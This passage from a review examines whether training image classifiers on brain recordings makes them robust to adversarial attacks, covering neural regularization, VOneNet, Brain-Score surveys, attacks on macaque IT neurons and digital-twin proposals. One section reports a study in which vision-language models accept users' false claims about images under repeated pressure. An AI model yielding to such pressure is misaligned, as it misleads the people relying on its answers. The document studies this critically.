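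A neurally regularized ResNet18 uses the same operations as any other ResNet18, with no added randomness, and nothing in the similarity loss rewards saturation. But the loss compares cosines, which don't depend on the length of the feature vectors, so training could change the scale of the scores. Running PGD with the DLR loss would test for this. The group released its code and trained networks, so others could run AutoAttack on them.

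### The gains next to adversarial training

The mouse target raised the median L-infinity distance from 0.64 to 0.87 grey levels. Li and colleagues cite 0.029, or 7.4 grey levels, for the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues. Training on the mouse data thus closed about 3% of the gap between an ordinary network and an adversarially trained one.

The two figures may not be directly comparable, because Li and colleagues used greyscale images and a different network, and they don't describe attacking the adversarially trained network with their own tuned methods. But 7.4 is plausible. Mądry and colleagues reported 45.8% accuracy under attacks of up to eight grey levels, so slightly more than half of the test images fail at or below that limit, and the median must be below eight. Even an error of a factor of two would leave adversarial training far ahead.

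The macaque IT study's attack budget is 0.25 grey levels, while the largest in the fMRI study is close to the eight grey levels common in tests on CIFAR10. A network whose median distance to misclassification is 0.87 grey levels already gets half the images wrong at a budget of 0.87, and it would probably get almost none right at eight.

Adversarial training has also improved since 2017. Researchers track its progress on RobustBench, a public leaderboard that reports each model's accuracy under AutoAttack. In 2022 it covered more than 120 defences, according to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022). In *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD* (2026), Al-Najjar and Jelasity attacked several strong models, some of them from RobustBench. The table gives results for wide residual networks from 2023,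 which combine adversarial training with diffusion models, a type of image generator.

| Images | Budget | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 | L-infinity, 8 grey levels | 93.3% | 70.7% |
| CIFAR10 | L2, 0.5 | 95.5% | 84.9% |
| CIFAR100 | L-infinity, 8 grey levels | 75.2% | 42.7% |
| Tiny ImageNet | L-infinity, 8 grey levels | 65.2% | 31.3% |

The attack was Auto-PGD aimed at about nine wrong categories, which was the most effective of AutoAttack's gradient attacks here. The full AutoAttack suite could lower these accuracies slightly. These networks may not be the best on the RobustBench leaderboard. On CIFAR100, a RobustBench model in the same study kept about 44% accuracy under attack.

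Neural regularization is supposed to help in several norms, so the L2 result is also a useful comparison. The mouse-trained network had a median L2 distance of 0.13. A colour image has three values per pixel, so the same change to every value gives an L2 distance $\sqrt{3}$ times as large, or about 0.23. The network in the table withstood changes with an L2 distance of 0.5 on 85% of images.

Computing time is no longer a good reason to avoid a strong test. Al-Najjar and Jelasity also devised a faster attack, which uses cross-entropy to find a starting point and the DLR loss for the main search. On the first network in the table, it reduced accuracy to 70.74% in about a seventh of the time the standard attack took to reduce it to 70.73%.

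### The case for neural regularization

Li and colleagues do not claim to match adversarial training. They point out that their network never trained on attacked images and that they designed the method to give it brain-like features, with robustness as one possible benefit. The method also takes less computation than seven-step adversarial training. Its gains appeared in several norms, whereas Li and colleagues expect adversarial training to overfit to one.

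Protection from adversarial training carries over to other norms better than this last point suggests, though the point is right in principle. In *Simulating a Primary Visual Cortex at the Front of CNNs Improves Robustness*, Dapello, Marques and colleagues (2020) took a ResNet-50 trained against L-infinity changes of four grey levels and attacked it with small budgets in L-infinity, L2 and L1. Its average accuracy across the three norms was 52.3%, compared with 62.4% on clean images and 16.4% for an ordinary ResNet-50 under the same attacks. The average could hide a weaker result in one norm, but the network must have had some protection outside L-infinity.

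The adversarially trained network did worse than the ordinary one on corrupted ImageNet images, classifying 32.3% correctly compared with 38.8%. Co-training on V1 helped most with noise and blur, so it and adversarial training could complement each other.

Li and colleagues suggest combining the neural target with adversarial training. A fair test would compare five networks of the same type: an ordinary one, one with the neural target, one with adversarial training, one with both, and one with adversarial training and a shuffled target. The last is needed because shuffled targets gave about half the gain in the mouse study. The network with both would have to beat the one with adversarial training alone under AutoAttack, or match it there and do better on corrupted images.

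The mouse target shifts a network towards coarse detail, which adversarially trained networks already rely on, so combining the two methods may add little over using one alone. The noise defence is another reason for caution, because it appeared to add ten points to adversarial training until Popovic and colleagues attacked it properly.

### VOneNet and the role of noise

In 2020, Dapello (who later co-led the IT study), Marques and colleagues replaced a network's first block with a fixed model of V1, the VOneBlock, instead of training the network to imitate recordings. They named the resulting networks VOneNets.

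The VOneBlock starts with Gabor filters, which respond to striped patches of a particular size, orientation and spatial frequency. The group drew these properties at random from the distributions that earlier studies measured in primate V1. Half of the 512 channels imitate simple cells, which respond only if the stripes are in the right position, and the rest imitate complex cells, which respond wherever the stripes fall within the patch. The block then adds random noise, and a trainable layer passes the result to the rest of the network. Only the layers after the VOneBlock learn from ImageNet.

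The noise imitates how V1 neurons vary between showings of the same image. The variance of a V1 neuron's spike count is roughly equal to its mean, and the VOneBlock follows the same rule. The group scaled the average response to 0.324 spikes, the value for real neurons in a 25-millisecond window. The standard deviation at that level is $\sqrt{0.324}$, or about 0.57, so a single unit's noise is larger than its average response.

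Noise in such a network makes its gradients random, so the group averaged ten gradients at every step of PGD, which cuts the random error to about a third. They computed these gradients through the VOneBlock to the pixels. They used L-infinity budgets of a quarter of a grey level and one grey level, with similarly small budgets in L2 and L1.

| ResNet-50 version | Clean images | White-box attacks | Corruptions |
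|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.6% | 16.4% | 38.8% |
| Adversarially trained | 62.4% | 52.3% | 32.3% |
| VOneNet | 71.7% | 51.1% | 40.0% |
| VOneNet without noise | 74.3% | 20.5% | 41.5% |

The last row follows from the differences the group reports. VOneNet nearly matched adversarial training under white-box attack and lost much less accuracy on clean images. When the group averaged the attack and corruption results, VOneNet was 3.3 points ahead.

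That comparison favours VOneNet, because the largest L-infinity budget tested was a quarter of the one used in adversarial training. The group acknowledges that adversarial training is still the strongest defence against the attacks used in training. VOneNet's accuracy fell to zero as the budget grew.

Removing the noise eliminated 30.6 of the 34.7 points that the VOneBlock had gained under attack, so V1's filters and cell types on their own added only about four points. But adding the same kind of noise after the first block of an ordinary ResNet-50 produced less than half of VOneNet's overall improvement on attacks and corruptions, so the filters and the noise evidently work better together.

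Noise can make the attack's gradients unreliable, which is masking, or training with noise can make the later layers more tolerant of variation in their input. To separate these effects, the group trained a VOneNet with noise and switched the noise off before attacking it. More than half of the gain remained. Noisy gradients can't explain the remaining gain, because the attacked network was no longer random. It must come from what the later layers learned, unless the gradients were misleading for some other reason.

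The rest of the gain is less certain. The group confirmed that larger budgets and more steps both made the attack more effective, but the noise defence that Popovic and colleagues broke had also passed standard checks like these. They broke it by averaging over 25 noise draws, whereas the VOneNet attack averaged over ten. Running the VOneNet attack with 10, 25 and 100 draws would show whether accuracy keeps falling as the number of draws increases.

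Work that extends VOneNet has not settled whether the gains survive strong attacks. Piper, Oliveira and Marques (2024), in *Explicitly Modeling Pre-Cortical Vision with a Neuro-Inspired Front-End Improves CNN Robustness*, placed a model of the retina and the next relay on the way to V1 in front of the VOneBlock. Adding both to a ResNet18 raised its accuracy on corrupted images by about 18% in relative terms. They did not evaluate the networks on attacks.

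Limiting VOneNet's front end to coarse detail, by removing its filters for high spatial frequencies, raised accuracy on corrupted images by 1.9 points but lowered accuracy under attack by 3.8 points. Accuracy on clean images also fell, by 4.7 points, which could account for the loss under attack.

The small contribution of V1's noise-free features is consistent with the small gain in adversarial robustness from mouse V1. Li and colleagues removed the variation between repeated showings of an image from their training target. In VOneNet, similar variation provided most of the protection, but as noise inside the network during training. One could add such noise to a neurally regularized network without new recordings, then attack it with the noise on, averaging the gradients, and again with the noise off.

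## Are brain-like models, and brains, more robust?

The experiments described so far tested the effect of changing a network's training. Researchers have also compared existing networks to see whether those that most resemble the visual system are also the most resistant to attack. On average the link is weak, and it seems to arise at least partly because making a network robust also makes it more like V1. Recordings from macaque IT suggest that single cortical neurons are about as easy to disturb as the units of an adversarially trained network.

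A comparison of existing networks can include far more networks than anyone could train on neural data, but it can't show what such training would do. Networks differ in architecture, size, training images and training method, and any of these could affect both their robustness and their similarity to the brain. For example, if adversarial training also made networks more like V1, robustness and similarity to V1 would be correlated even if the similarity did nothing for robustness. A weak correlation is also hard to interpret, because few existing networks learned from brain data and their similarity scores vary mostly for other reasons. A score may also combine one property that matters for robustness with many that don't. Dapello and colleagues had better grounds for a causal claim about IT, because they varied the weight of the neural term themselves.

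### A survey of existing networks

Hoak and colleagues took their networks from Brain-Score, a public library that scores vision models on their similarity to primates. The first version of their survey covered 118 networks, and the published version covers 144, scored on 105 benchmarks. Neural benchmarks compare a network's activity with recordings from V1, V2, V4 and IT. Behavioural benchmarks compare its choices and errors with people's. Engineering benchmarks measure performance on tasks such as classifying distorted images, mostly without a direct comparison to people or brains.

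The group averaged each network's scores within each type of benchmark and measured the network's accuracy under AutoAttack at three small L-infinity budgets. The table shows what share of the variance in that accuracy each average explains across the 144 networks.

| Average score | 0.25 grey levels | 0.5 grey levels | 1 grey level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural | 9.4% | 4.0% | 2.9% |
| Behavioural | 5.7% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
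| Engineering | 19.4% | 7.4% | 2.3% |

The best neural figure corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.31. At the two smaller budgets, the engineering score predicted robustness better than similarity to the brain did. The shares were higher in the earlier version, at up to 13% for neural, 7.1% for behavioural and 27% for engineering scores, but the order was the same. Part of the decline at larger budgets may be a floor effect, because networks that get almost every attacked image wrong can't differ much in accuracy.

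Some individual benchmarks predicted robustness better than the average scores did. Under the strongest attack, the best neural predictor was how well a network matches V2 responses to natural-looking textures. Networks that relied on an object's shape when shape and texture conflicted also tended to be more robust. At small attack budgets, networks that have trouble recognising distorted silhouettes, as people do, tended to be more robust too. Hoak and colleagues conclude that processing texture and shape as people do is a promising route to robustness.

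That conclusion needs some caution. Testing 105 benchmarks at three attack budgets gives 315 correlations, and about 16 would pass the usual significance threshold by chance. The group plots them on a colour scale from about −0.4 to 0.4, so even the best single benchmarks probably leave most of the variation unexplained. The general patterns also changed between versions of the paper. In the first, correlations for neural benchmarks were fairly stable as the attack grew stronger, while those for engineering benchmarks depended heavily on the task. The published version, which added networks and changed the type of correlation, reports the reverse.

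Scores on fMRI benchmarks tended to have the most negative correlations with robustness. Yet Shao and colleagues made networks more robust by training them on fMRI responses. These results are compatible because a network can score well on an fMRI benchmark for reasons unrelated to what such training changes.

When the group plotted the networks by their benchmark scores, the robust ones formed a tight cluster and the others were scattered. They take this as a sign that a specific kind of alignment leads to robustness. But the survey includes adversarially trained networks, which probably make up much of the robust cluster. Their shared training could explain both the robustness and the similar scores.

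The survey also leaves out all seven VOneNets, which have a hand-built model of V1 at the front, because AutoAttack would not run on them. Hoak and colleagues attribute this to altered or masked gradients and suggest that earlier work may have overestimated the robustness of VOneNets. But the failed runs don't show how VOneNets would fare against an attack that averages over their noise, and more than half of their robustness gain remained with the noise switched off. The survey's test of brain-like models is also missing some of those most deliberately designed to resemble the brain.

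### Sycophancy in twelve vision-language models

In *Gaslight, Gatekeep, V1–V3*, Shah, Singh and colleagues (2026) looked for a similar link in vision-language models, which answer questions about images in text. They measured how well each model's image-processing part predicts human fMRI responses. They then told each model false things about photographs, such as that a visible object wasn't there, and pressed it again if it disagreed. A model's sycophancy rate is the share of 6,400 such claims that it eventually accepted.

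Across 12 models, those that better predicted responses in early visual cortex tended to be less sycophantic, with a correlation of −0.44. Similarity to visual cortex as a whole did not correlate significantly with sycophancy. The group calls early visual alignment a reliable predictor because a bootstrap confidence interval, from −0.74 to −0.03, excludes zero. However, their permutation test gives a one-sided p-value of 0.071, above the usual 0.05 threshold. The standard formula for a correlation from 12 observations gives an interval from about −0.81 to 0.18, so the data are compatible with either a strong negative relationship or none.

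The strongest result in the study is a correlation of −0.60 between early visual alignment and how often a model accepted false claims that an object is absent ($p = 0.040$). The study tested 30 combinations of brain region and type of claim, and one or two of them would reach that level by chance. Correcting for 30 tests would require a p-value below 0.0017.

The models aren't fully independent either, since several share a type of image encoder. Two models from one family have identical sycophancy rates at both stages, to a tenth of a percentage point, and a third model has the same rate at the first stage. Some rates may therefore reflect a habit of answering the same way whatever the image shows. The study suggests a hypothesis to test on more models, but its title's claim that early visual alignment "shields" them goes well beyond the evidence. The study also measures resistance to verbal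 pressure, which is a different property from resistance to altered pixels.

### Response spectra in V1

A theory that Stringer and colleagues developed from recordings of mouse V1, about how populations of neurons encode images, gives a reason to expect V1 to be robust. *Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum* (Kong, Margalit and colleagues, 2022) applies the theory to macaques and artificial networks. A population's eigenspectrum lists the variance of its responses along each principal component, from largest to smallest. In V1, it roughly follows a power law, with the variance of component $n$ proportional to $n^{-\alpha}$, so a larger exponent $\alpha$ means a faster decay.

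The first components reflect coarse image features, and the later ones reflect fine detail. With 1,000 components and an exponent of 1, the last 900 account for 31% of the variance. With an exponent of 0.5, they account for 70%, which means much more of the response depends on fine detail.

A rough calculation shows why a slow decay makes responses sensitive to small changes. Components that encode finer features rise and fall more quickly as the image changes. If images vary along $d$ independent dimensions, the number of components that fluctuate no faster than a rate $k$ grows as $k^d$, so component $n$ fluctuates at a rate of about $n^{1/d}$. Its contribution to the squared slope of the population response is its variance times the square of that rate, which gives a total of

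$$\sum_n n^{-\alpha}\, n^{2/d}.$$

As the number of components grows, this sum stays finite only if $\alpha > 1 + 2/d$. Natural images vary in so many ways that $2/d$ is small and the threshold is close to 1. If $\alpha$ is below this threshold, a tiny change in the image could cause an arbitrarily large change in the response of a sufficiently large population.

This argument implies only limited protection against an attacker. It concerns the average slope over natural images, but an attacker looks for the steepest direction and may move the image away from anything natural. Any real network also has a finite number of units, so its slope is finite for any exponent.

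Kong and colleagues found exponents of at least about 1 in both species. The macaque estimate is less certain because it came from only 166 neurons, compared with roughly 10,000 for the mouse. They also compared a ResNet-50 and a ResNet-18 with adversarially trained versions of each. The robust versions had higher exponents throughout the network, as the theory predicts, but still well below 1.

The exponent predicted robustness poorly across a wider set of 40 networks. Its correlation with accuracy under attack was 0.36, and the relationship did not hold when the group used a different regression method to choose each network's most V1-like layer. Accuracy under attack correlated more strongly (0.54) with how closely a network's preferred spatial frequencies matched those of macaque V1, and most strongly (0.77) with how accurately the network predicted responses in macaque V1.

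That last figure is much higher than any in the Brain-Score survey, and the choice of networks may explain some of the difference. Of the 40 networks, 26 were trained in the ordinary way and 14 were trained to be robust. If robust training improves both accuracy under attack and prediction of V1 responses, the two groups will form separate clusters, and a line through both will slope upwards even if the two measures are unrelated within each cluster. The comparison of matched pairs supports this explanation, because there the robust training came first and the better match to V1 followed.

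Neural regularization depends on the opposite effect, that matching V1 makes a network robust. Kong and colleagues think this is likely and cite the mouse and macaque training experiments as support. They also describe a more direct test of the theory by Nassar and colleagues, who penalised networks whose exponents differed from 1. The penalty required no recordings, and it made networks more robust to attack on a small set of handwritten digits. If it also worked on photographs, an experimenter could use a measured property of V1 without matching its responses image by image.

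### Robust networks that differ from primates

If robustness and similarity to the brain were closely linked, adversarially trained networks should resemble both V1 and later visual areas. Qian, Geisler and Wei (2025) tested this in *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation*. For each pair of categories, such as cars and chairs, they found the direction in a network's last hidden layer that best separates the two. An image's position along that direction is its decision variable, which measures how strongly the representation favours one category over the other. They did the same with V4 and IT recordings from two macaques, then correlated the network's decision variables with the monkeys' across images of the same category.

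Noise in the recordings lowers such correlations. To correct for this, the group split the neurons into two halves, did the same with the network's units, and measured how well the halves of each agreed. If a network and a monkey correlate at 0.30, and the halves of each correlate at 0.50 and 0.72 respectively, the corrected correlation is $0.30/\sqrt{0.50 \times 0.72}$, or 0.50.

| Comparison | Average decision-variable correlation |
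|---|---|
| One monkey with the other | 0.57 |
| 43 ordinary networks with the monkeys | 0.29 |
| Nine adversarially trained networks with the monkeys | 0.27 |
| Adversarially trained networks with each other | 0.69 |

Adversarial training made networks with different architectures converge on similar decisions, but not on the monkeys' decisions. This is consistent with the tight cluster of robust networks in the Brain-Score survey, since networks can be close to each other without being close to the brain.

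The result is consistent with the better match to V1, because an adversarially trained network could acquire more V1-like early features and still combine them differently from IT when it separates objects. The evidence comes from only two animals, with about 100 neurons from each, and from images of only eight categories. A larger sample might reveal a small improvement.

Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) also found a gap when they compared classifiers with human judgements in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*. They used controversial stimuli, which are images made so that two classifiers confidently disagree. They chose four adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers, which kept between 42% and 62% accuracy under AutoAttack at four grey levels. For each pair of classifiers, a search algorithm adjusted the input to an image generator until one classified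 the image as, say, a lion and the other as a race car. The group made 1,008 such images, and ten of the 60 participants chose between the two categories for each one.

Each classifier agreed with people 48.6% to 51.3% of the time on the images made to target it, no better than chance. Each person's answer matched the majority choice of the other participants at least 85% of the time, so the images weren't simply ambiguous.

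The near-chance figures are less striking than they look, because the two targeted classifiers always give opposite answers. A person must therefore agree with exactly one of them, so the average over the four classifiers has to be 50%. The lack of a standout classifier is more informative. In the group's simulations, a classifier that categorised images as people do would have agreed with them about 86% of the time, and the other three would have averaged about 38%.

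The test on 17 other robust classifiers avoids this constraint, because the group didn't use those classifiers to make the images. The classifiers agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time on average, while participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. The more robust of the 17 did not agree with participants more often, but all were among the most robust classifiers available, so their robustness varied less than it would in a broader sample.

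Reznik and colleagues explain the gap by noting that adversarial training penalises changes of category only within a small distance of each training photograph. It doesn't directly constrain where the boundaries lie farther away, where many of the controversial images probably fall. The experiment included no ordinary classifiers, so it doesn't show whether adversarial training had made the tested classifiers' judgements more like people's. An earlier study by Tal Golan (one of the group) and others suggests that it may have. When a robust and an ordinary network disagreed about small, simple images, people tended to agree with the robust one.

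### Attacking neurons in macaque IT

The case for training on cortical data depends on cortical representations being robust. *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations* (Guo, Lee and colleagues, 2022) tested this with adversarial attacks on neurons in a macaque's IT. The study that trained networks on EEG is by a different group, whose lead author is also called Guo.

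They measured how far an attack could move the response $r_i$ of a recording site $i$, relative to the site's normal range:

$$\tilde{s}_i(\epsilon) = \frac{1}{\sigma_i}\,\mathbb{E}_x\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_2 \le \epsilon} \left|r_i(x)-r_i(x+\delta)\right|\right].$$

Here $\sigma_i$ is the standard deviation of the site's responses to many unaltered images. If $\sigma_i$ is 10 spikes per second and the worst change within the budget moves the response by 15 spikes per second on average, the sensitivity is 1.5. The same measure applies to a unit in an artificial network, whatever the scale of its activity.

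Researchers can't compute gradients through a monkey's brain, so the group attacked a predictive model of the neurons and showed the animal the resulting images. They started from an adversarially trained ResNet-50, added a readout for 21 recording sites, and used PGD to find the image changes that would most raise or lower each site's predicted response. After a day of recording, they retrained the model on the monkey's responses to the original and altered images, then used it to make new attacks for the next day. Between the second and sixth days, the effect of the smallest attacks on the neurons grew 2.7-fold.

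Random variation in firing could make neurons seem sensitive, because the absolute difference between two noisy responses is above zero even when changing the image has no effect. The group therefore counted a change in response as positive if it went in the direction the previous day's model had predicted, and as negative otherwise. If a site's response randomly rises or falls by 3 spikes per second, the average absolute change is 3, but the average under this rule is about 0.

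At the same budgets, attacks moved the units of an ordinary ResNet-50 by more than ten times their normal variation. The IT sites were about a tenth as sensitive as those units, which fits the usual belief that primate vision is more robust, but they were slightly more sensitive than the units of two adversarially trained networks. The true gap between the IT sites and these two networks may be larger, because the attacks on the monkey relied on an imperfect model, while those on the networks used exact gradients and kept the best of 100 attempts for each unit.

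The changes to the images were small. At an L2 budget of 1, or about two thirds of a grey level per value, people trying to detect the change were right 51% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. With an average budget of about 4, altered images from a site's least preferred category evoked as strong a response as images from its favourite one. With a budget of 10, or 6.6 grey levels per value, they evoked 310 spikes per second, compared with 216 for the favourite category.

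To choose a starting network, the group tried networks trained with various attack budgets. A moderately robust one matched IT best on CKA, on linear prediction of the responses and on how well its attacks transferred to the neurons. Qian and colleagues found no such advantage, but their measure uses only the directions that separate categories. Adversarial training may therefore improve the overall match to IT without improving the part that determines a decision.

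The result suggests that a network whose units perfectly reproduced the responses of these IT sites, including their responses to altered images, would be about as robust at that level as adversarial training can already make it. That would still be a large improvement on an ordinary network, and far more than the small gains from training on recordings so far. But the result gives little reason to expect neural regularization with IT recordings to protect against small changes better than adversarial training, the standard defence.

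The monkey saw the images only briefly, which limits how far this conclusion extends. Each image appeared for 100 milliseconds, followed by a grey screen for another 100, and the group counted spikes from 70 to 170 milliseconds after the image appeared. That window mostly captures the first wave of activity through the visual system. With more time, signals from other areas could correct the response, and eye movements would shift the image on the retina. Guo and colleagues' argument that further experiments on these sites could only confirm their finding holds only for equally brief presentations. The recordings also come from one animal.

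Recognition may still be more robust than any single neuron, a possibility the paper also raises. Each attack targeted only one site. If a decision depends equally on 100 neurons and an attack shifts one of them by a standard deviation without affecting the others, their average shifts by only a hundredth of that amount. But pooling alone can't fully explain robustness, because an ordinary ResNet-50 also combines many units in its final decision, and an attacker can fool it by pushing many of them slightly in the same direction. The brain would need some way of detecting or correcting such coordinated changes, either across the population in IT or in an area that reads from it.

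Primate recognition may also be less robust than people assume. Guo and colleagues point out that earlier attempts to mislead people or monkeys used much larger changes, such as 32 grey levels in an experiment on people with limited viewing time. They propose attacking behaviour the same way they attacked the neurons, using people's answers to improve each round of images.

If any extra protection comes from how neurons in inferior temporal (IT) cortex respond together, a model trained to match the similarities between their responses to different images could gain some of it, provided the recordings include responses to altered images. If the protection arises after IT, even a perfect copy of IT would lack it.

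## Could cortical data scale into a robustness method?

Most experiments so far have used small classifiers and recorded responses to fewer than 25,000 different images. Some researchers propose recording from visual cortex on a much larger scale, fitting a predictive model to the recordings, and using that model to train AI systems. Current equipment is probably good enough to produce accurate models of early visual areas. It is much less certain that these models would respond correctly to adversarial images, or that more neural data would provide robustness that adversarial training can't provide more cheaply.

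### The roadmap's proposal

*NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024) gives the fullest version of the proposal. This roadmap assesses several ways in which neuroscience might make AI safer. The first is to build large predictive models, called sensory digital twins, that estimate how neurons respond to arbitrary images or sounds. Andreas Tolias, a co-author, also worked on the mouse V1 study.

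The plan starts with recording thousands of neurons while animals view varied pictures and films. Researchers then train a network in which a shared core turns each image into features, and a separate readout for each neuron combines those features into a predicted response. The trained network could supply training targets for a classifier or serve as a robust network itself. Researchers could also analyze its internals to learn how it forms robust representations, then build the same principle into other systems.

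Mineault and colleagues knew of no one who had tried the most direct test: training a network only to imitate neural data at scale, then attacking it. To predict the result, they ran simulations in which an adversarially trained network, the teacher, stood in for the brain. Unlike a brain, it could supply unlimited noise-free responses. They used MNIST-1D, a set of artificial signals that a computer can generate in unlimited numbers. One student network learned only the teacher's labels. Another learned the labels and also matched the similarities between the teacher's responses to clean examples, as in the mouse study.

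With the smallest training set and an attack budget of 0.16, the student that learned only labels was 45% accurate, and the one that also matched similarities was 62% accurate. Adversarial training without a teacher's similarities gave 68%, and combining the two methods added at most one point. A student can therefore gain much of a teacher's robustness from clean examples, as it did in the macaque V1 study when the teacher was the Oracle. But in both cases the teacher was an artificial network, and a network can imitate another network more easily than it can imitate a brain.

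When the group repeated the simulation on CIFAR10 and added noise to the teacher's responses, the gain shrank and eventually disappeared. They conclude that there is "a rather narrow *direct* path" from neural data to robust networks, and are more hopeful that understanding the brain will inspire new algorithms.

### What the predictive model contributes

The proposal depends on a predictive model because single responses are noisy. Li and colleagues found that, in mouse V1, these responses make much weaker targets than a model's denoised predictions.

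A predictive model can also estimate cortical responses to images that no animal has seen. ImageNet's standard training set has about 1.2 million photographs. Without pauses, showing each one to a mouse for half a second would take 167 hours, and showing each ten times would take ten weeks. A model fitted to a few hours of data can estimate the responses to all these photographs, and other laboratories can reuse it without recording from animals themselves.

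To estimate how many hours a good model needs, Mineault and colleagues combined results from ten studies. Their measure was the fraction of explainable variance explained, which is the share of a neuron's repeatable response that the model predicts. It followed an S-shaped curve in the logarithm of recording time $t$,

$$\mathrm{FEVE}=\sigma(a\log t+c),\qquad \sigma(u)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}.$$

Extending the curves to 80% gave estimates of about 3 hours for macaque V1, 8 for mouse V1 and 26 for macaque V4. The studies used different images and processing, so these areas can only be compared roughly. In most of the studies, the test images also resembled the training images, so these estimates are a best case.

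The hours refer to learning the responses of individual neurons; the core improves much more slowly. In one set of mouse data, the group estimated a slope $a$ of 1.13 for the readouts and 0.15 for the core, whose curve depends on recording time multiplied by the number of neurons. Raising a curve from 60% to 80% means raising the odds, $\sigma/(1-\sigma)$, from 1.5 to 4, a factor of 2.67. With natural logarithms, that takes $2.67^{1/1.13}$, or 2.4 times as much data, at the readout's slope, and $2.67^{1/0.15}$, or nearly 700 times as much, at the core's slope. Laboratories can reach the larger factor only by pooling many animals and sessions.

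Pooling recordings from different animals seems to work within a species. Wang, Fahey and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*, trained a shared core on recordings from mouse visual cortex. According to Mineault and colleagues, the recordings covered about 66,000 neurons in eight mice watching natural films. With this core, 16 minutes of recording from a new mouse gave predictions as good as 76 minutes did without it. Pooling recordings from different people may be harder. *Scaling laws for decoding images from brain activity* (2025) covers the reverse problem, using fMRI, EEG and similar recordings to reconstruct what a person saw. Performance rose with more data from each person, but adding people helped little and sometimes hurt.

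### The recordings now available

Several other datasets are much larger than those in the early robustness experiments. *A simplified minimodel of visual cortical neurons* describes mouse V1 recordings with up to ten times as many images as Li and colleagues showed. *MEIcoder* (2025) lists two public mouse collections, Brainreader and SENSORIUM 2022. For macaques, *Diverse task-driven modeling of macaque V4 reveals functional specialization towards semantic tasks* adds V4 neurons to a V1 set that matches the one Safarani and colleagues used. *A modular semantic-structural pipeline for visual decoding from primate spiking data* analyses the THINGS Ventral Stream Spiking Dataset, which covers V1, V4 and IT. In *STSBench* (2026), Trepka, Xia and colleagues recorded neurons in the superior temporal sulcus that belong to the pathway that processes motion and spatial relations.

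| Dataset | Subjects | Neurons or sites | Pictures or films |
|---|---|---|---|
| *A simplified minimodel of visual cortical neurons* | 6 mice | 29,608 in V1, about half of them reliable | 32,440 to 52,868 images |
| Brainreader | 22 mice | About 8,100 per mouse in V1 | About 5,000 images per mouse |
| SENSORIUM 2022 | 5 mice | About 7,900 per mouse in V1 | About 5,000 images per mouse |
| V1 and V4 recordings | 2 macaques | 458 in V1, 255 in V4 | Tens of thousands of images |
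| THINGS Ventral Stream Spiking Dataset | 2 macaques | 15 electrode arrays in V1, V4 and IT | Over 20,000 images |
| STSBench | Macaques | Over 2,000 neurons | Thousands of films |

CORnet-S trained with IT recordings did not become more robust on new categories, but those recordings covered only ten kinds of object. Repeating the experiment with the THINGS macaque data, which covers a broad range of objects, would test whether narrow coverage caused the failure. Each THINGS training photograph appeared only once, for 200 milliseconds, so the experiment would need a good predictive model of IT.

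Such a model may be difficult to build. The fMRI study found larger gains with later visual areas, but responses in those areas are also harder to predict. *Letting the neural code speak* (2026) modeled macaque neurons and kept those whose predicted responses correlated at more than 0.4 with their average recorded responses. This threshold retained 84% of the V1 neurons but only 52% of those in V4. The roadmap estimates recording times for areas up to V4, but not for IT.

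Recording equipment is improving. Mineault and colleagues estimate that the number of neurons recorded at once doubles every 1.6 years with imaging and every 5.2 years with electrodes. If this growth were the only source of extra data, the 700-fold increase in the example above would take about 15 years with imaging and 49 with electrodes, which have produced most macaque IT recordings.

### Errors on unfamiliar and attacked images

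A predictive model is itself an artificial network, and researchers usually test it on images much like those they fitted it to, so good scores leave its behaviour on other images uncertain. *Beyond Neural Activity Prediction* (2026) calls this underdetermination, meaning that models can predict mouse V1 responses well and still differ in the computations that produce those predictions. *How 'Neural' is a Neural Foundation Model?* (2026) examined the model of Wang and colleagues and found that it processes stimuli differently from the mouse, which makes it only a "partial digital twin".

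For adversarial robustness, what matters is how the responses change when someone alters the image slightly. Let $r(x)$ be the neurons' true response to an image $x$, $g(x)$ the model's prediction and $f(x)$ the output of a classifier trained to match the model. For an altered image,

$$\|f(x+\delta)-r(x+\delta)\|\le\|f(x+\delta)-g(x+\delta)\|+\|g(x+\delta)-r(x+\delta)\|.$$

Training on clean images directly reduces only the first term on the right, and only where $\delta$ is zero. An experimenter could also reduce it for altered images by training on the model's predicted responses to them, which requires no extra recording time. But the second term would remain. If an attack changes a neuron's real response by 1 spike and the model's prediction by 8, a classifier that copies the model perfectly will also change by 8, so extra labels from the model would train the classifier to have the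 same weakness.

The attacks on macaque IT neurons suggest that this gap can be large. Retraining the predictive model on the monkey's responses to altered images made its smallest attacks 2.7 times as effective. The earlier versions had therefore predicted poorly which changes mattered, even though they began with an adversarially trained network. An attacker could also use the released model to build adversarial examples that might transfer to any classifier trained to match it.

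Mineault and colleagues say the lack of recorded responses to adversarial images is a bottleneck. They propose collecting them in a closed loop, where each round of recordings improves the model that designs the next round of attacks. They also suggest adversarially training the predictive model and anchoring it to those recordings. This should make the targets more stable, but some of the robustness would come from adversarial training. A fair comparison would give a second network the same adversarial training without neural data.

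If IT neurons are about as sensitive as the units of an adversarially trained network, even a perfect model of them built from closed-loop recordings would mainly reproduce a level of robustness that engineers can already achieve.

### Whether more neural data would help

No published experiment seems to have varied the amount of recording over a wide range and measured robustness at each step. In 2019, a reviewer of the paper by Li and colleagues asked whether more data would give a better result. The closest evidence is in the paper's supplement, where a network trained with a target from one scan resisted noise about as well as one trained with the average of eight. That comparison isn't controlled, because the networks also differed slightly in the weight of the neural term.

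Other results also hint that the benefit levels off early, at least for V1. The pixel-based target worked with only 100 images in its similarity table. The AlexNet thesis used far more IT recordings than the other studies but still describes the improvement as relatively small. But these experiments provide little evidence about whether more varied images would help. Eight scans of the same 5,000 photographs give a cleaner estimate of the same similarities, whereas recording responses to new kinds of object would add new information.

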